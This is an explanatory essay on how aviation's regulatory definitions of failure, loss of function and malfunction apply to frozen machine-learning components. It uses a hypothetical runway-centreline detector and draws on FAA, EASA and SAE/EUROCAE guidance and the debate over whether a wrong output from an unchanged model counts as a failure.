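# Loss of function and malfunction in machine-learning components: aviation's definition of failure applied to models that degrade without breaking

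## What aviation rules mean by failure, error and a machine-learning constituent

In aviation safety engineering, a failure is an occurrence after which a component can no longer function as intended. The term covers both loss of function, where the component stops doing its job, and malfunction, where it keeps working but not as its designers intended. Engineers settled on this definition for pumps, valves, sensors and flight computers, which mostly work until something in them breaks. It fits machine-learning components badly because their behaviour comes from training on example data. Such a component can return a wrong answer while its hardware and software run exactly as built and nothing inside it has changed. Whether that answer counts as a failure affects how an aircraft maker must argue that the component is safe. Regulators are only now drafting their first rules for machine learning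 on board aircraft.

A runway detector is a landing aid that films the runway during the approach. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and a display shows the figure to the pilot. One day the detector might stop, leaving the display blank, and the pilot would land without it. Another day the display might read 7 metres right when the aircraft is 2 metres left of the centreline. The figure would be steady and plausible but wrong by 9 metres. If the pilot steered until the display read zero, the aircraft would end up 9 metres left of the centreline, two-fifths of the way to the edge of a runway 45 metres wide.

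### Failure

The central rule is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations for transport-category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes one acceptable way to comply with it in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular defines a failure as any event that disturbs the working of a component so that it "no longer functions as intended". This definition explicitly includes loss of function and malfunction, but the FAA defines neither term. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nearly the same definition in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on the equivalent European rule, but with the wording "can no longer function as intended".

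The two versions are equivalent for a seized pump but may not be for the runway detector. The FAA's wording refers to what a component does, while EASA's refers to what it is capable of doing, and a detector that is wrong about one image and right about the next has arguably kept its capability. Both versions also contain the words "no longer", which fit a part that once worked better than they fit a model that would have given the same wrong answer on its first day in service.

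Both authorities note that errors may cause failures but are not themselves failures. If an engineer specifies the wrong material for a seal and the seal leaks in flight, the specification is the error and the leak is the failure. The FAA also distinguishes failures from external events, which originate outside the aeroplane. Its examples include gusts, icing and runway conditions. Low sun on wet asphalt is therefore an external event, even if it causes the detector to be off by 9 metres.

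The FAA defines a failure mode as a specific way in which "a system, equipment, hardware item, or piece-part may fail". The list doesn't mention software items, although software can be part of a system. For a component such as the detector, it is most useful to describe the failure mode by what happens to the output figure, which may be missing, frozen or wrong by several metres.

A latent failure is one that nobody detects, and no system announces, when it occurs. The wrong offset, unlike the blank display, is not obvious, and if neither the system nor the crew notices it in time to act, it is an undetected malfunction. Latent failures also include unnoticed losses of function, such as a backup pump that stopped working weeks before anyone needs it. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as is practical. These are failures that could combine with another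 failure or event to produce a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. For those that remain, one acceptable test is that the average failure rate multiplied by the time the failure may go unnoticed should not exceed 1/1000. This test requires a failure rate, which is much harder to obtain for a trained model than for a hydraulic valve, whose rate comes from service records.

### Failure conditions and their limits

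Regulators set probability limits for failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft or the people in and around it, rather than for each failure of each part. The FAA's definition covers any such condition that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to, taking into account the phase of flight, adverse operating conditions and external events. Because the definition includes errors, even someone who denies that the 9-metre offset is a failure has to assess its effect on the aircraft.

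The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and ties each to a permitted probability.

| Class | Effect on the aeroplane | Effect on the flight crew | Upper limit, average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or operational capability | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slight reduction in capability or safety margins | Slightly more workload | On the order of 10⁻³ |
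| Major | Significant reduction in capability or safety margins | Physical discomfort or significantly more workload | On the order of 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in capability or safety margins | Distress or workload too great for accurate, complete work | On the order of 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | On the order of 10⁻⁹ |

A hazardous condition may also involve serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew, and a catastrophic one involves multiple fatalities, defined as two or more. In addition, a single failure must not be enough to cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. The FAA does not ask manufacturers to prove the probability figure for minor conditions by calculation.

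The average probability per flight hour is the number of times analysts expect the condition to occur over the entire life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. In practice, analysts usually calculate it as *p*/*T*, where *p* is the probability that the condition arises on a typical flight and *T* is the mean duration of a flight. A hypothetical fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly 75,000 hours would accumulate 37.5 million hours. A condition at 10⁻⁵ per hour would occur 375 times in that fleet, less than once per aircraft. At 10⁻⁷ it would occur about four times, and at 10⁻⁹ the odds are roughly 26 to 1 that it would never occur. These figures agree with the FAA's descriptions of the same limits, in which a hazardous condition may occur "a few times" in the life of the entire fleet and a catastrophic one is not expected to occur. The FAA treats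 the numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgment, and meeting them does not by itself prove compliance.

The runway detector has at least two failure conditions. Losing the offset display on a clear day, when the pilot can see the runway, is probably minor. A misleading offset that the pilot believes, close to the ground and in poor visibility, could well be hazardous. The FAA tells analysts to consider such factors. Bad weather can make an effect worse, while a crew that recognises the problem and has time to respond can reduce it. If those two classifications are right, the permitted probability of the second condition is ten thousand times smaller than that of the first, even though both involve the same camera, network and display.

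### The hazard assessment and the two routes to safety

The classification comes from a functional hazard assessment (FHA), which starts with a list of the functions that the aircraft and its systems perform. For each function, analysts ask what would happen if it were absent or wrong, both alone and in combination with other functions, and assign a severity class. They do this early in the design, without considering how the function will be implemented, so the FHA for "show lateral offset from the centreline" would be much the same whether a neural network or a radio receiver supplied the figure.

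Two documents from the standards body SAE International describe the larger process that includes this step. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A covers safety assessment. (SAE published the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* in June 2026.) The FHA sets the safety objectives. A preliminary system safety assessment then examines whether the proposed architecture can meet them and sets requirements for individual parts, and a final system safety assessment checks the finished design. During this process, analysts use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a bottom-up study of how each part can fail and what effects follow.

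The FHA provides input to two kinds of safety argument. For parts that can wear out or break at random, the analyst estimates failure rates, combines them and compares the result with the limit for the failure condition. Analysts do not assign such rates to design errors. The FAA notes that engineers once found these errors by exhaustive testing, which may be impossible or impractical for complex, integrated systems. Manufacturers can instead use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work meant to give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The work is more rigorous when the possible effects are more severe. Engineers express this rigour as a development assurance level (DAL), which in the basic scheme runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B for hazardous, C for major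 and D for minor, to E for no safety effect.

The classification of the 9-metre offset therefore matters. If it is a failure with a rate, the analyst can add that rate to the others, whereas the manufacturer has to address the consequence of a development error through the quality of the development process, without a number in the calculation. The dispute over whether an unchanged model can fail is largely about which of these two arguments applies.

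### Three senses of "error"

The word "error" causes a good deal of confusion here, because engineers from three backgrounds use it for three different things.

In the FAA's circular, an error is something a person does or omits. It can be an omission or wrong action by a pilot or mechanic, or a development error, which is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. For a learned component, the definition must also cover mistakes in data and training. Labelling two hundred training images with the centreline of the wrong one of two parallel runways is a development error, just as a misplaced minus sign in the code is.

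In dependability theory, the branch of computer science that studies how far people can justifiably rely on a system, an error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state. A fault, such as a flaw in the code or a damaged memory cell, produces an error, and if the error reaches the output and makes the service incorrect, the result is a failure. These definitions work well for conventional software, where a designer can usually specify what value a variable should hold. They work less well for a neural network such as the runway detector, whose intermediate layers hold thousands of numbers. An engineer may be able to show afterwards that the network confused a taxiway edge with a runway edge, but can't call any one of those numbers incorrect, because nobody specified what it should have been.

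Finally, a prediction error is the absolute difference |*ŷ* − *y*| between the displayed offset *ŷ* and the true offset *y*. If *y* = −2 metres (left of the centreline) and *ŷ* = +7 metres, the prediction error is 9 metres. Practically every output of the detector has some prediction error, and most of these errors are harmless. A detector that is typically off by 40 centimetres works as intended if its requirement allows a metre. Prediction errors are easy to compute on test images, where someone has measured the true offset, but impossible to compute directly in flight, where the detector is needed because the true offset is unknown.

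None of the three implies either of the others. The two hundred bad labels may do no harm if the aircraft never flies to the airport in question. Glare can hide the centreline in an image so completely that even the best possible estimator would miss by metres, without any culpable mistake in development. EASA seems to recognise the difference, since Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning lists adapting assurance methods to catch development errors and dealing with the particular uncertainties of machine learning as separate challenges.

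### The machine-learning constituent

To apply any of these terms, one has to know where the component begins and ends. This is less obvious for a learned component than for a pump, because a network does nothing useful without the code that prepares its input and interprets its output. EASA draws the boundary around the machine-learning constituent, which is the part of a system that contains one or more trained models, together with their pre- and post-processing.

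The same idea underlies ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing jointly. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to an FAA technical meeting, describes the constituent as a bounded set of models and the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". It may contain whole software and hardware items or form part of one item. Its boundary marks where conventional system development gives way to a process designed for learning. In the runway detector, the constituent would include the code that crops and normalises the image, the network, and the code that converts the network's output into metres. The camera and the display are outside it, and the ordinary rules apply to them.

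The committee drew this line because of a gap in the existing standards. Conventional certification assumes that people design the software and that an auditor can trace each piece of source code to a requirement. With a trained model, a machine produces the low-level design, and its details do not trace directly to anything the aircraft needs. For example, there is a requirement for the offset but not for any individual weight in the network.

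A frozen model's parameters do not change once it is in service. The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 will cover only frozen models trained beforehand on examples with known correct answers. On sound hardware, and with ordinary deterministic code around it, a frozen model always returns the same output for the same input. An engineer could replay the image from the bad approach a year later and get the same 9-metre mistake. This repeatability makes a frozen model far easier to test than one that keeps learning in flight. Because its parameters are fixed, the model also cannot wear out, so the usual account of physical failure, in which a sound part deteriorates, does not apply to it.

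The last of EASA's terms, the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of operating conditions for which the constituent is designed. For the runway detector, the ODD might consist of daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, paved runways with painted centrelines, and the last 3 kilometres before touchdown. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, reports that developers have had little help in writing either one and proposes a tabular language for both.

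The ODD determines what "as intended" means. The detector's ODD excludes night, so a wrong figure at night is hard to call a departure from its intended function, even if it is dangerous. But a manufacturer cannot escape responsibility by defining the ODD narrowly, because Section 25.1309 also requires equipment that matters to safety to function properly across the aeroplane's operating and environmental conditions. The FAA reads this as the full normal operating envelope. If the aeroplane may land at night but the detector's ODD ends at dusk, there must be another safeguard, such as an operating limitation or a device that switches the display off.

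### Where the rules stand

No binding aviation rule yet says how the definition of failure applies to a trained model. The most advanced regulatory text is EASA's Concept Paper, which is still guidance. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. One of its examples is a visual landing guidance system, developed with the company Daedalean, that closely resembles the runway detector. EASA expressly describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance, though the agency may draw on it in individual certification projects. As an initial limit on criticality, EASA did not expect to accept machine-learning constituents that contain items at the two highest airborne assurance levels, A and B, until it had more experience with the technology.

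In June 2026 the agency published a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation that can run without a person present (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August. Formal rulemaking had begun separately on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA presents it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The specifications are generic and come with guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would connect them to the existing rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's survey of its work for a September conference of civil aviation chiefs lists the first notice but not the second (EASA, 2026).

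The second notice is more relevant to the meaning of failure. In the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, EASA lists all related certification specifications and the relevant guidance among the texts it intends to amend. These could in principle include AMC 25.1309. Until EASA amends it, its definition of failure, written for valves and flight computers, still applies.

The industry standard, ED-324, is also late. In August 2025, after a first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it among the standards under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are not due until mid-2027.

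The parts of Draft 7 that the committee presented in 2025 apply the idea of random failure only to hardware: sensors, processors, memory and data links. The draft assigns no failure modes to the model itself. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and with the acceptance of some error, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with a strict choice between correct and incorrect. On this view, a "correct" detector may still be off by 9 metres occasionally, provided that such errors are rare enough.

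The draft keeps the functional hazard assessment, and a manufacturer may use the standard only if that assessment calls for level C or lower. The runway detector would easily qualify if a blank display were the only thing that could go wrong. If the assessment finds a believable wrong offset to be hazardous, the detector starts at level B, and the manufacturer will have to either redesign the surrounding system until level C is enough or leave out the neural network.

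## Whether a wrong output from an unchanged model is a failure

The draft standard treats a deployed model as software, and a long-standing school of thought in aviation holds that software cannot fail. A program may contain mistakes, but it contained them on the day it shipped, and it does not wear out. For the runway detector, the argument has four steps:

1. A failure is a change from working to not working.
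2. A frozen model computes the same function every day.
3. Its wrong answer to a given image was therefore already there at delivery.
4. So the wrong answer reveals a development error, and nothing has failed.

Some steps in the argument are sounder than others. Its appeal is that an identical new detector would also show 7 metres right, and it would be odd to say that a new unit had failed.

### What has to change

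EASA's phrase "can no longer function as intended" seems to suggest that something must have changed, but it doesn't specify what. On a narrow reading, the part itself must change, as when a seal hardens or a memory cell stops working. On a broad reading, a part has failed if it does not provide a function the aircraft needs now.

Suppose a mechanic assembles a backup pump with its impeller backwards. Nobody notices until the main pump stops and the backup moves almost no fluid. Few engineers would write in an incident report that the backup pump had not failed, but the narrow reading implies exactly that, because the pump never worked.

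The narrow reading is also hard to reconcile with the authorities' remark that errors may cause failures. A coding mistake changes nothing in the program when it takes effect, so on this reading it could make the surrounding equipment fail but never the program itself. A defender can accept that and say that programs have errors but only equipment fails. This is consistent, but it doesn't settle the case of the detector, because a machine-learning constituent can include hardware as well as software.

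Ganesh Pai, a safety researcher with the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, takes a broad view in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). He counts development errors, including errors in requirements, among the causes of both loss of function and malfunction. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the general vocabulary standard for software engineering, goes further. It defines a failure as either the termination of a system's ability to perform a required function or "its inability to perform within specified limits", as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reports. A system that never worked can meet the second part of that definition. The standard does not bind aviation authorities, but it covers this case, which the words "no longer" in their definition leave in doubt.

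### What stays the same

The claim that a frozen model computes the same function every day is nearly true. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) note in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* that when engineers retrain a frozen, or static, model on fleet data, they replace it with a new one.

Determinism, as Pai defines it, covers only identical inputs, and a camera on a moving aircraft almost never takes the same picture twice. Two successive images may differ by a few pixels, and determinism alone does not rule out an error of 40 centimetres on one and 9 metres on the next. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, states that a model also responds consistently to similar inputs. Training aims for this consistency, but a manufacturer has to demonstrate it, and the paper lists robustness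 among the unsolved problems of certification. It also points out that developers train models on powerful computers and then run them on much more limited avionics, which can introduce subtle discrepancies. "The same function" therefore has to mean the function as it runs on board the aircraft.

Even if the model's function stays the same, an answer that is wrong today may have been right at delivery. Let *f* be the function that the model computes and *g* the true relation between images and offsets. An answer to image *x* is exactly right when *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*). Freezing the model fixes *f* but not *g*. If a mechanic refits the camera half a metre further to one side, the same image now corresponds to an aircraft position half a metre from the earlier one. A prediction error of 80 centimetres, within a tolerance of one metre, can become 1.3 metres without any change in the model. This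 is a special case, however. For the image with low sun on wet asphalt, *g* has not changed, so the answer was already wrong at delivery.

### Wrong outputs that the requirement allows

A wrong answer can reveal a development error only if there was a mistake somewhere in development, such as the two hundred mislabelled images. But suppose the labels are clean and the requirement is an offset estimate accurate to within one metre in 99.9% of images across the operational design domain. At ten images a second, the detector makes about 450 estimates during a 45-second approach, so the requirement allows roughly one bad estimate in every two approaches. A detector with this error rate satisfies its requirement, and there may have been no mistake in its development. The 9-metre reading is then neither a failure, if failure means a change in the part, nor evidence of a development error.

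A requirement that lets some wrong outputs through isn't necessarily mistaken, because the safety assessment may have set that allowance deliberately. Pai works through a system that warns taxiing crews when they approach a No Entry sign, using a neural network to spot the signs. From an existing safety assessment, he derives an allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs the network misses. The designers planned for missed signs within that allowance.

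Another reply places the mistake in the learning process and assumes that a better process would have produced no wrong answers. Pai traces imperfect generalisation, a model's failure to extend what it learned to every new input, partly to ignorance of the true function and partly to the limits of sampling. Better work can reduce both, but nobody can collect every possible image of every runway. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition of learning assurance, which requires developers to correct errors in the learning process until the constituent meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". Specifying a level implies that a corrected model may still give some wrong answers.

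A third possibility is to give these outputs a category of their own. Zeller (2023), in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, argues that analysts must consider weaknesses in the algorithms themselves as well as assess failures as ARP4761 does. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise from such weaknesses when nothing is broken. The vocabulary of section 25.1309 has failures, errors and external events, and a tolerated wrong output doesn't fit comfortably under any of them unless "failure" is given the broad reading.

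In the draft ED-324, SAE International and EUROCAE try to avoid an extra category by allowing a "correct and qualified" model to enter service with open problem reports, which record known problems that the manufacturer has not resolved by the time of approval. EASA (2022) covers this practice in AMC 20-189, for airborne electronics that could contribute to major, hazardous or catastrophic conditions. Open problem reports suit a specific defect, such as a program that mishandles one range of longitudes, better than they suit a model, because the images that a model gets wrong may be scattered across the whole domain and mostly unknown.

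### The fault-error-failure chain

Dependability theory also treats a failure as a change, but in what the user receives. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's service as its behaviour as perceived by its users. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. The period of incorrect service that follows is an outage, and the return to correct service is a restoration. These definitions don't require anything inside the system to change. If the detector is off by 40 centimetres in one image, 9 metres in the next and 30 centimetres in the one after that, it has failed and recovered within a fraction of a second, with the same parameters throughout.

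Avizienis and colleagues describe a chain in which a fault leads to an error and the error leads to a failure. In the runway detector, training might leave the network prone to mistake a bright taxiway edge for the edge of the runway. This weakness is the fault, and it stays dormant through months of overcast approaches. Then low sun on wet asphalt produces an activation pattern, the theory's term for an input that makes a dormant fault active. The network's internal state now represents the wrong edge, which is an error. The error passes from layer to layer, and the detector fails when the error reaches the constituent's output as 7 metres right. That failure is an external fault for the display and the pilot downstream, and the chain can continue until the aircraft is in the wrong place.

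On this view, much of the argument against calling the wrong output a failure is sound but applies to the fault instead. The fault was already in the model at delivery, and the failure occurred later, during the approach.

The scheme also covers requirements that tolerate some wrong outputs. Avizienis and colleagues judge a failure against what the system is meant to do, so a service that complies with its written specification can still fail. They call it a dependability failure when a system's service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The 9-metre reading would be a service failure even in a detector that meets its 99.9% requirement, and a detector that gave more wrong outputs than the requirement allows would have a dependability failure as well. Avizienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", since someone has to judge what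 the function was meant to be.

In the chain from fault to error to failure, the fault is the concept that fits a learned model least well. In a program, an engineer can usually point to the offending line. In a network, the cause may be a shortage of wet runways in the training set, or the limit of what the network could learn from the images it had. The theory allows either to count as a fault, because it defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, but calling the finite size of a data set a fault seems strained. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), which adapts the chain to neural networks, refers instead to insufficiencies in the trained model. It also places the failure later in the chain, counting an erroneous model output as a safety-related failure only if post-processing does not compensate for it well enough to prevent a possible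 unsafe action. If a filter in the detector discards any jump of 9 metres between two images, the bad estimate remains an error inside the constituent and the pilot never sees it.

Both sides compare models with ordinary software, so the comparison does not settle whether a wrong output from an unchanged model is a failure. In road-vehicle safety, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concludes that learned components have some distinctive faults, in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set, but no distinctive failure modes. Any of these faults results in an incorrect output for some input, as in most software failures. Jones (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, a short post to the System Safety mailing list, says more bluntly that learned models are essentially programs, and that programs do not always behave as people expect.

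### The dispute in the standards committee

The same mailing list carries a rare public account of how aviation's standards writers divided over this. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) reported that August that a question had come up in the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee about whether a model, and therefore the constituent that contains it, has failure modes and failure rates. He wrote that the topic was already controversial, with opinion divided just as it is over conventional software. He also accused EASA of inconsistency for accepting failure modes and failure rates for models in the proposed Issue 02 of its Concept Paper while holding that software has neither. He asked the list for opinions and arguments.

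Pai cited no text for EASA's position on software, and the agency's published statements are more guarded than his summary. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) describes development assurance as an acceptable but not the only way to show that airborne software complies with the rules. In an earlier exchange with Airbus over a proposed amendment, NPA 2016-07, EASA explained that it translates the safety objective for development errors into a level of confidence in the development process, so that "extremely improbable", for instance, becomes level A.

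This explains why software receives no failure rate, but it does not commit EASA to the view that software has no failure modes. Pai's accusation is weak on failure modes because an engineer can describe how a program's output may go wrong (a missing value, a frozen value, a wrong sign) without being able to say how often.

According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), EASA regards an estimate of a model's probability of failure as necessary for certification, although not sufficient. The agency does not ask for such an estimate for ordinary software. This difference has a reasonable defence. The requirement for an ordinary program usually allows no wrong outputs, so a single one shows that somebody made a mistake. A model's requirement sets an acceptable number of wrong outputs, and someone has to check that the model stays within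 it. But anyone who defends EASA this way can no longer claim that a model is just software.

Neither EASA nor the committee seems to have answered Pai in public. By August 2025 the committee's draft had adopted the software position. Pai's 2025 paper combines the two positions. He accepts that a static model is systematically right or wrong on each input, but still treats its incorrect responses as failures. In his account, chance comes from which images the aircraft encounters. He gives the learned component a development assurance level and a probability limit, and expects regulators to demand both.

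The FAA has so far avoided a general answer by working case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. That function is only level D, so it mattered little whether a poor suggestion counted as a failure.

### Four cases of cause

The two views agree most readily about a corrupted weight. Suppose a cosmic ray flips one bit in the memory that holds the detector's parameters. The model is no longer the one the manufacturer froze, and a healthy unit would give a different answer for the same image. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* treats a similar example, a neuron that randomly changes its connection, as a conventional fault that only looks specific to machine learning.

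The size of the effect depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, whereas flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into a number with 39 digits. In the first case the memory has a fault but the detector still works as intended, so even here a change in the part does not by itself mean that the constituent has failed. If an engineer instead corrupts the weight while converting the model for the aircraft's computer, every unit in the fleet will have the same bad value, and it is a development error.

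A failed camera is harder to classify. Suppose the camera freezes and keeps sending the same image, taken when the aircraft was 3 metres right of the centreline. The detector then reports 3 metres right for the rest of the approach. On the narrow reading, only the camera has failed, since the model gives a good answer for the image it receives. In dependability theory, the detector fails as well, because its users receive a wrong offset, and the camera's failure is the external fault that caused it. The two readings differ mostly in where the event is recorded, provided the analyst counts it only once. The calculation should include the camera's failure rate, but the model's figures should exclude it. Pai excludes it by assuming a working, calibrated and firmly mounted camera before deriving any performance requirement for the model. But if the detector is required to recognise a frozen image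 and mark its output invalid, failing to do so is the detector's own failure.

For an input outside the operational design domain, whether a wrong output is a failure depends on what people intended. The detector's domain requires visibility above 5 kilometres, so an approach in 4 kilometres of haze is outside it. The model does not change at that boundary and may well keep giving good offsets. If it gives a bad one, there is no failure under the narrow reading, and possibly no error in the model either. In dependability theory, the next step is to examine the specification. Agogino and colleagues want a system's domain to include all foreseeable operating conditions, so if haze is common at the airports in question, whoever left it out made a requirements error. If the flight manual forbids use in haze and the crew relied on the display anyway, the crew made the error. If a visibility sensor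 should have switched the display off but did not, the sensor has failed.

An attacker could lay white strips beside the centreline so that the network mistakes them for it. Avizienis and colleagues call an attack a malicious external fault, which usually succeeds only if the system already contains an internal fault, the vulnerability. Their chain from fault to error to failure can include both faults, and it ends here in a failure of the detector. Someone who holds that models cannot fail would treat the altered image as another input, for which the output was fixed at delivery. On that view, there is a development error only if somebody required the detector to resist such attacks.

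The first issue of ED-324 will not require it, because information security is out of scope. SAE International and EUROCAE reported in August 2025 that EUROCAE's working group had just approved a subgroup on the subject. EUROCAE lists the planned assessment of security concerns as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Ordinary test statistics are little help against an attacker, because a detector that errs on one image in a million will err every time if the attacker can produce that image at will.

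### What depends on the answer

If the 9-metre reading is only a symptom of a development error, the manufacturer treats it like a bug. Engineers look for the mistake, correct the data or the training, and seek approval for a new frozen model. If the detector already meets its requirement and they find no mistake, they have nothing to correct.

If a wrong output is a failure, the analyst has to describe its mode, trace its effects and estimate how often it will occur. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition also applies, so a manufacturer could not rely on one detector to prevent such a condition, however rarely the detector is wrong. The manufacturer can in principle rely on a single program developed to level A, because the program's errors do not count as failures. This difference is still theoretical for learned models, because neither EASA nor the draft standard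 would yet allow one at that level.

The choice of words can also hide a cause. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) assessed the safety of a system that uses neural networks to identify the devices connected to an avionics computer, such as cabin and emergency lights. They list "wrong detection" as a failure mode, with effects that range from a light of the wrong colour to a potential fire. They attribute it to software errors and to failures or changes in the connected devices. That list includes the network misclassifying a healthy device only if "software errors" covers ordinary prediction errors. They do call for extra protection in the system's architecture, but an analyst who took the list literally could overlook misclassification by the network, which is the most ordinary cause.

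It is safer to record the wrong offset as a failure mode at the constituent's output and to record its cause separately, whether a damaged weight, a bad image, a labelling mistake or the limit of what the network learned. This follows the broad reading of EASA's definition and lets the analyst count the hazard without first showing that an engineer made a mistake.

The opposing argument still matters to anyone who adopts this practice, because two copies of a frozen model share every weakness, whereas hardware failures in separate units are often independent. Avizienis and colleagues note that channels of identical design can protect against physical faults, but that design faults reliably triggered by the same input call for separate designs. Suppose that a detector misleads the pilot on one approach in a thousand. Two identical detectors would both do so on one approach in a million if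 their errors were independent. But they face the same runway in the same glare, so they will tend to be wrong together, and the true figure could be close to one in a thousand.

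## Loss of function and malfunction in a learned component

A spare detector is most useful when the main one goes blank, because the pilot can see that the offset is missing and look at the spare. If the main detector shows 7 metres right while the spare shows 2 metres left, the pilot has two plausible figures and may not know which to follow. If both detectors make the same mistake, the pilot can't tell from the displays that anything is wrong.

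Safety engineers assess loss of function and malfunction separately, even when both come from the same component, because a loss is usually visible and a malfunction may go unnoticed. After a loss, the crew can respond with a backup or with a procedure such as a go-around, in which they break off the approach and climb away. If they don't notice a malfunction, they may act on the faulty output. In AC 25.1309-1B, the FAA lets analysts assume that a crew will respond correctly to a failure if the indications are recognisable and the response does not take too much work. Analysts can't assume this when the component gives a steady, believable but wrong figure, because the crew has no reason to respond.

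### Lost and misleading instruments

The attitude display is a good example from conventional equipment. It shows the aircraft's pitch and bank, and pilots depend on it to keep the aircraft upright in cloud, where they cannot see the horizon. An airliner normally has a primary attitude display for each pilot and a smaller standby display.

The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), an advisory circular on electronic displays, classifies the loss of all primary attitude displays as major to hazardous, depending on the design, and misleading attitude information on both primary displays as catastrophic. The probability limit for the misleading case is therefore 100 to 10,000 times lower. Pilots turn to the standby when the primary displays go blank, but if both show the same false bank angle, the pilots may roll the aircraft out of level flight to correct it, and the standby will look like the faulty instrument.

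Misleading information on one primary display is classified as hazardous, but the circular's attitude examples do not include the loss of a single primary display. If the standby has also failed, misleading information on one primary display is classified as catastrophic, because the crew may be unable to tell which primary display is correct.

The FAA's examples for other instruments follow this pattern only in part.

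| Information | Class if lost | Class if misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, all primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Required indications, more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Required indications, one engine | Major | Major |
| Navigation, both pilots | Major | Major to hazardous |
| Crew alerts | Major | Major |

The FAA classifies an engine power indication that reads too high during take-off as catastrophic, because the aircraft may then run off the end of the runway at high speed or hit an obstacle. The agency says it has debated and upheld this classification many times.

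A loss can also be the worst outcome. Losing every attitude display, including the standby, is catastrophic because the crew has no backup. Losing all heading displays is also catastrophic. Misleading headings on both pilots' primary displays are only major to hazardous, but in that case the crew may still have a standby compass. The FAA gives these classifications as examples, and a manufacturer still has to assess its own design.

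The deciding factor is often whether the crew notices the malfunction. The FAA divides display malfunctions into those that the system flags or the crew can easily detect, and those that the crew can hardly detect, so they assume the display is correct. "Misleading" refers to the undetected cases. The runway detector's 9-metre error could be either kind. From 3 kilometres away, 9 metres spans about 0.17 degrees, a third of the width of the full moon, so the pilot is unlikely to see the discrepancy, but it would be obvious over the start of the runway in good visibility.

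Timing also affects how serious a loss is. *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén) assesses an imagined landing aid called the Smart Eye, which uses neural networks to find runway lights, surfaces and markings in haze and reports to the pilot which of them it has found. The pilot needs this information at the decision height, where the approach may continue only if certain objects are in view, and again at 100 feet above the touchdown zone. If the Smart Eye has found nothing by the decision height, the failure condition is minor. A loss below that height is major, and a loss below 100 feet is hazardous. The pilot goes around in all three cases, but with less and less room to do so. If the Smart Eye matches what it has found to the wrong known object, the condition is catastrophic, because the pilot cannot detect the mistake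 and will follow the guidance.

A display that normally shows a number goes blank when it fails, but a warning system normally shows nothing, so the crew may not notice when it stops working. In his safety assessment of the system that warns taxiing crews about No Entry signs, Pai therefore names the failure condition "Loss of RAP alert (crew unaware)", where RAP stands for restricted areas proximity. He classifies both this loss and a malfunction of the alert as minor, because the pilot's own lookout remains the main protection. So the rule that malfunctions are worse than losses holds best for functions that produce output continuously and have a backup. The runway detector meets both conditions as long as the pilot can land without it.

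### A working test for a single output

Four questions are enough to classify most outputs of a model:

1. Did the component deliver an output?
2. Did the output arrive on time?
3. Did the component mark it as valid?
4. Was it within the requirement?

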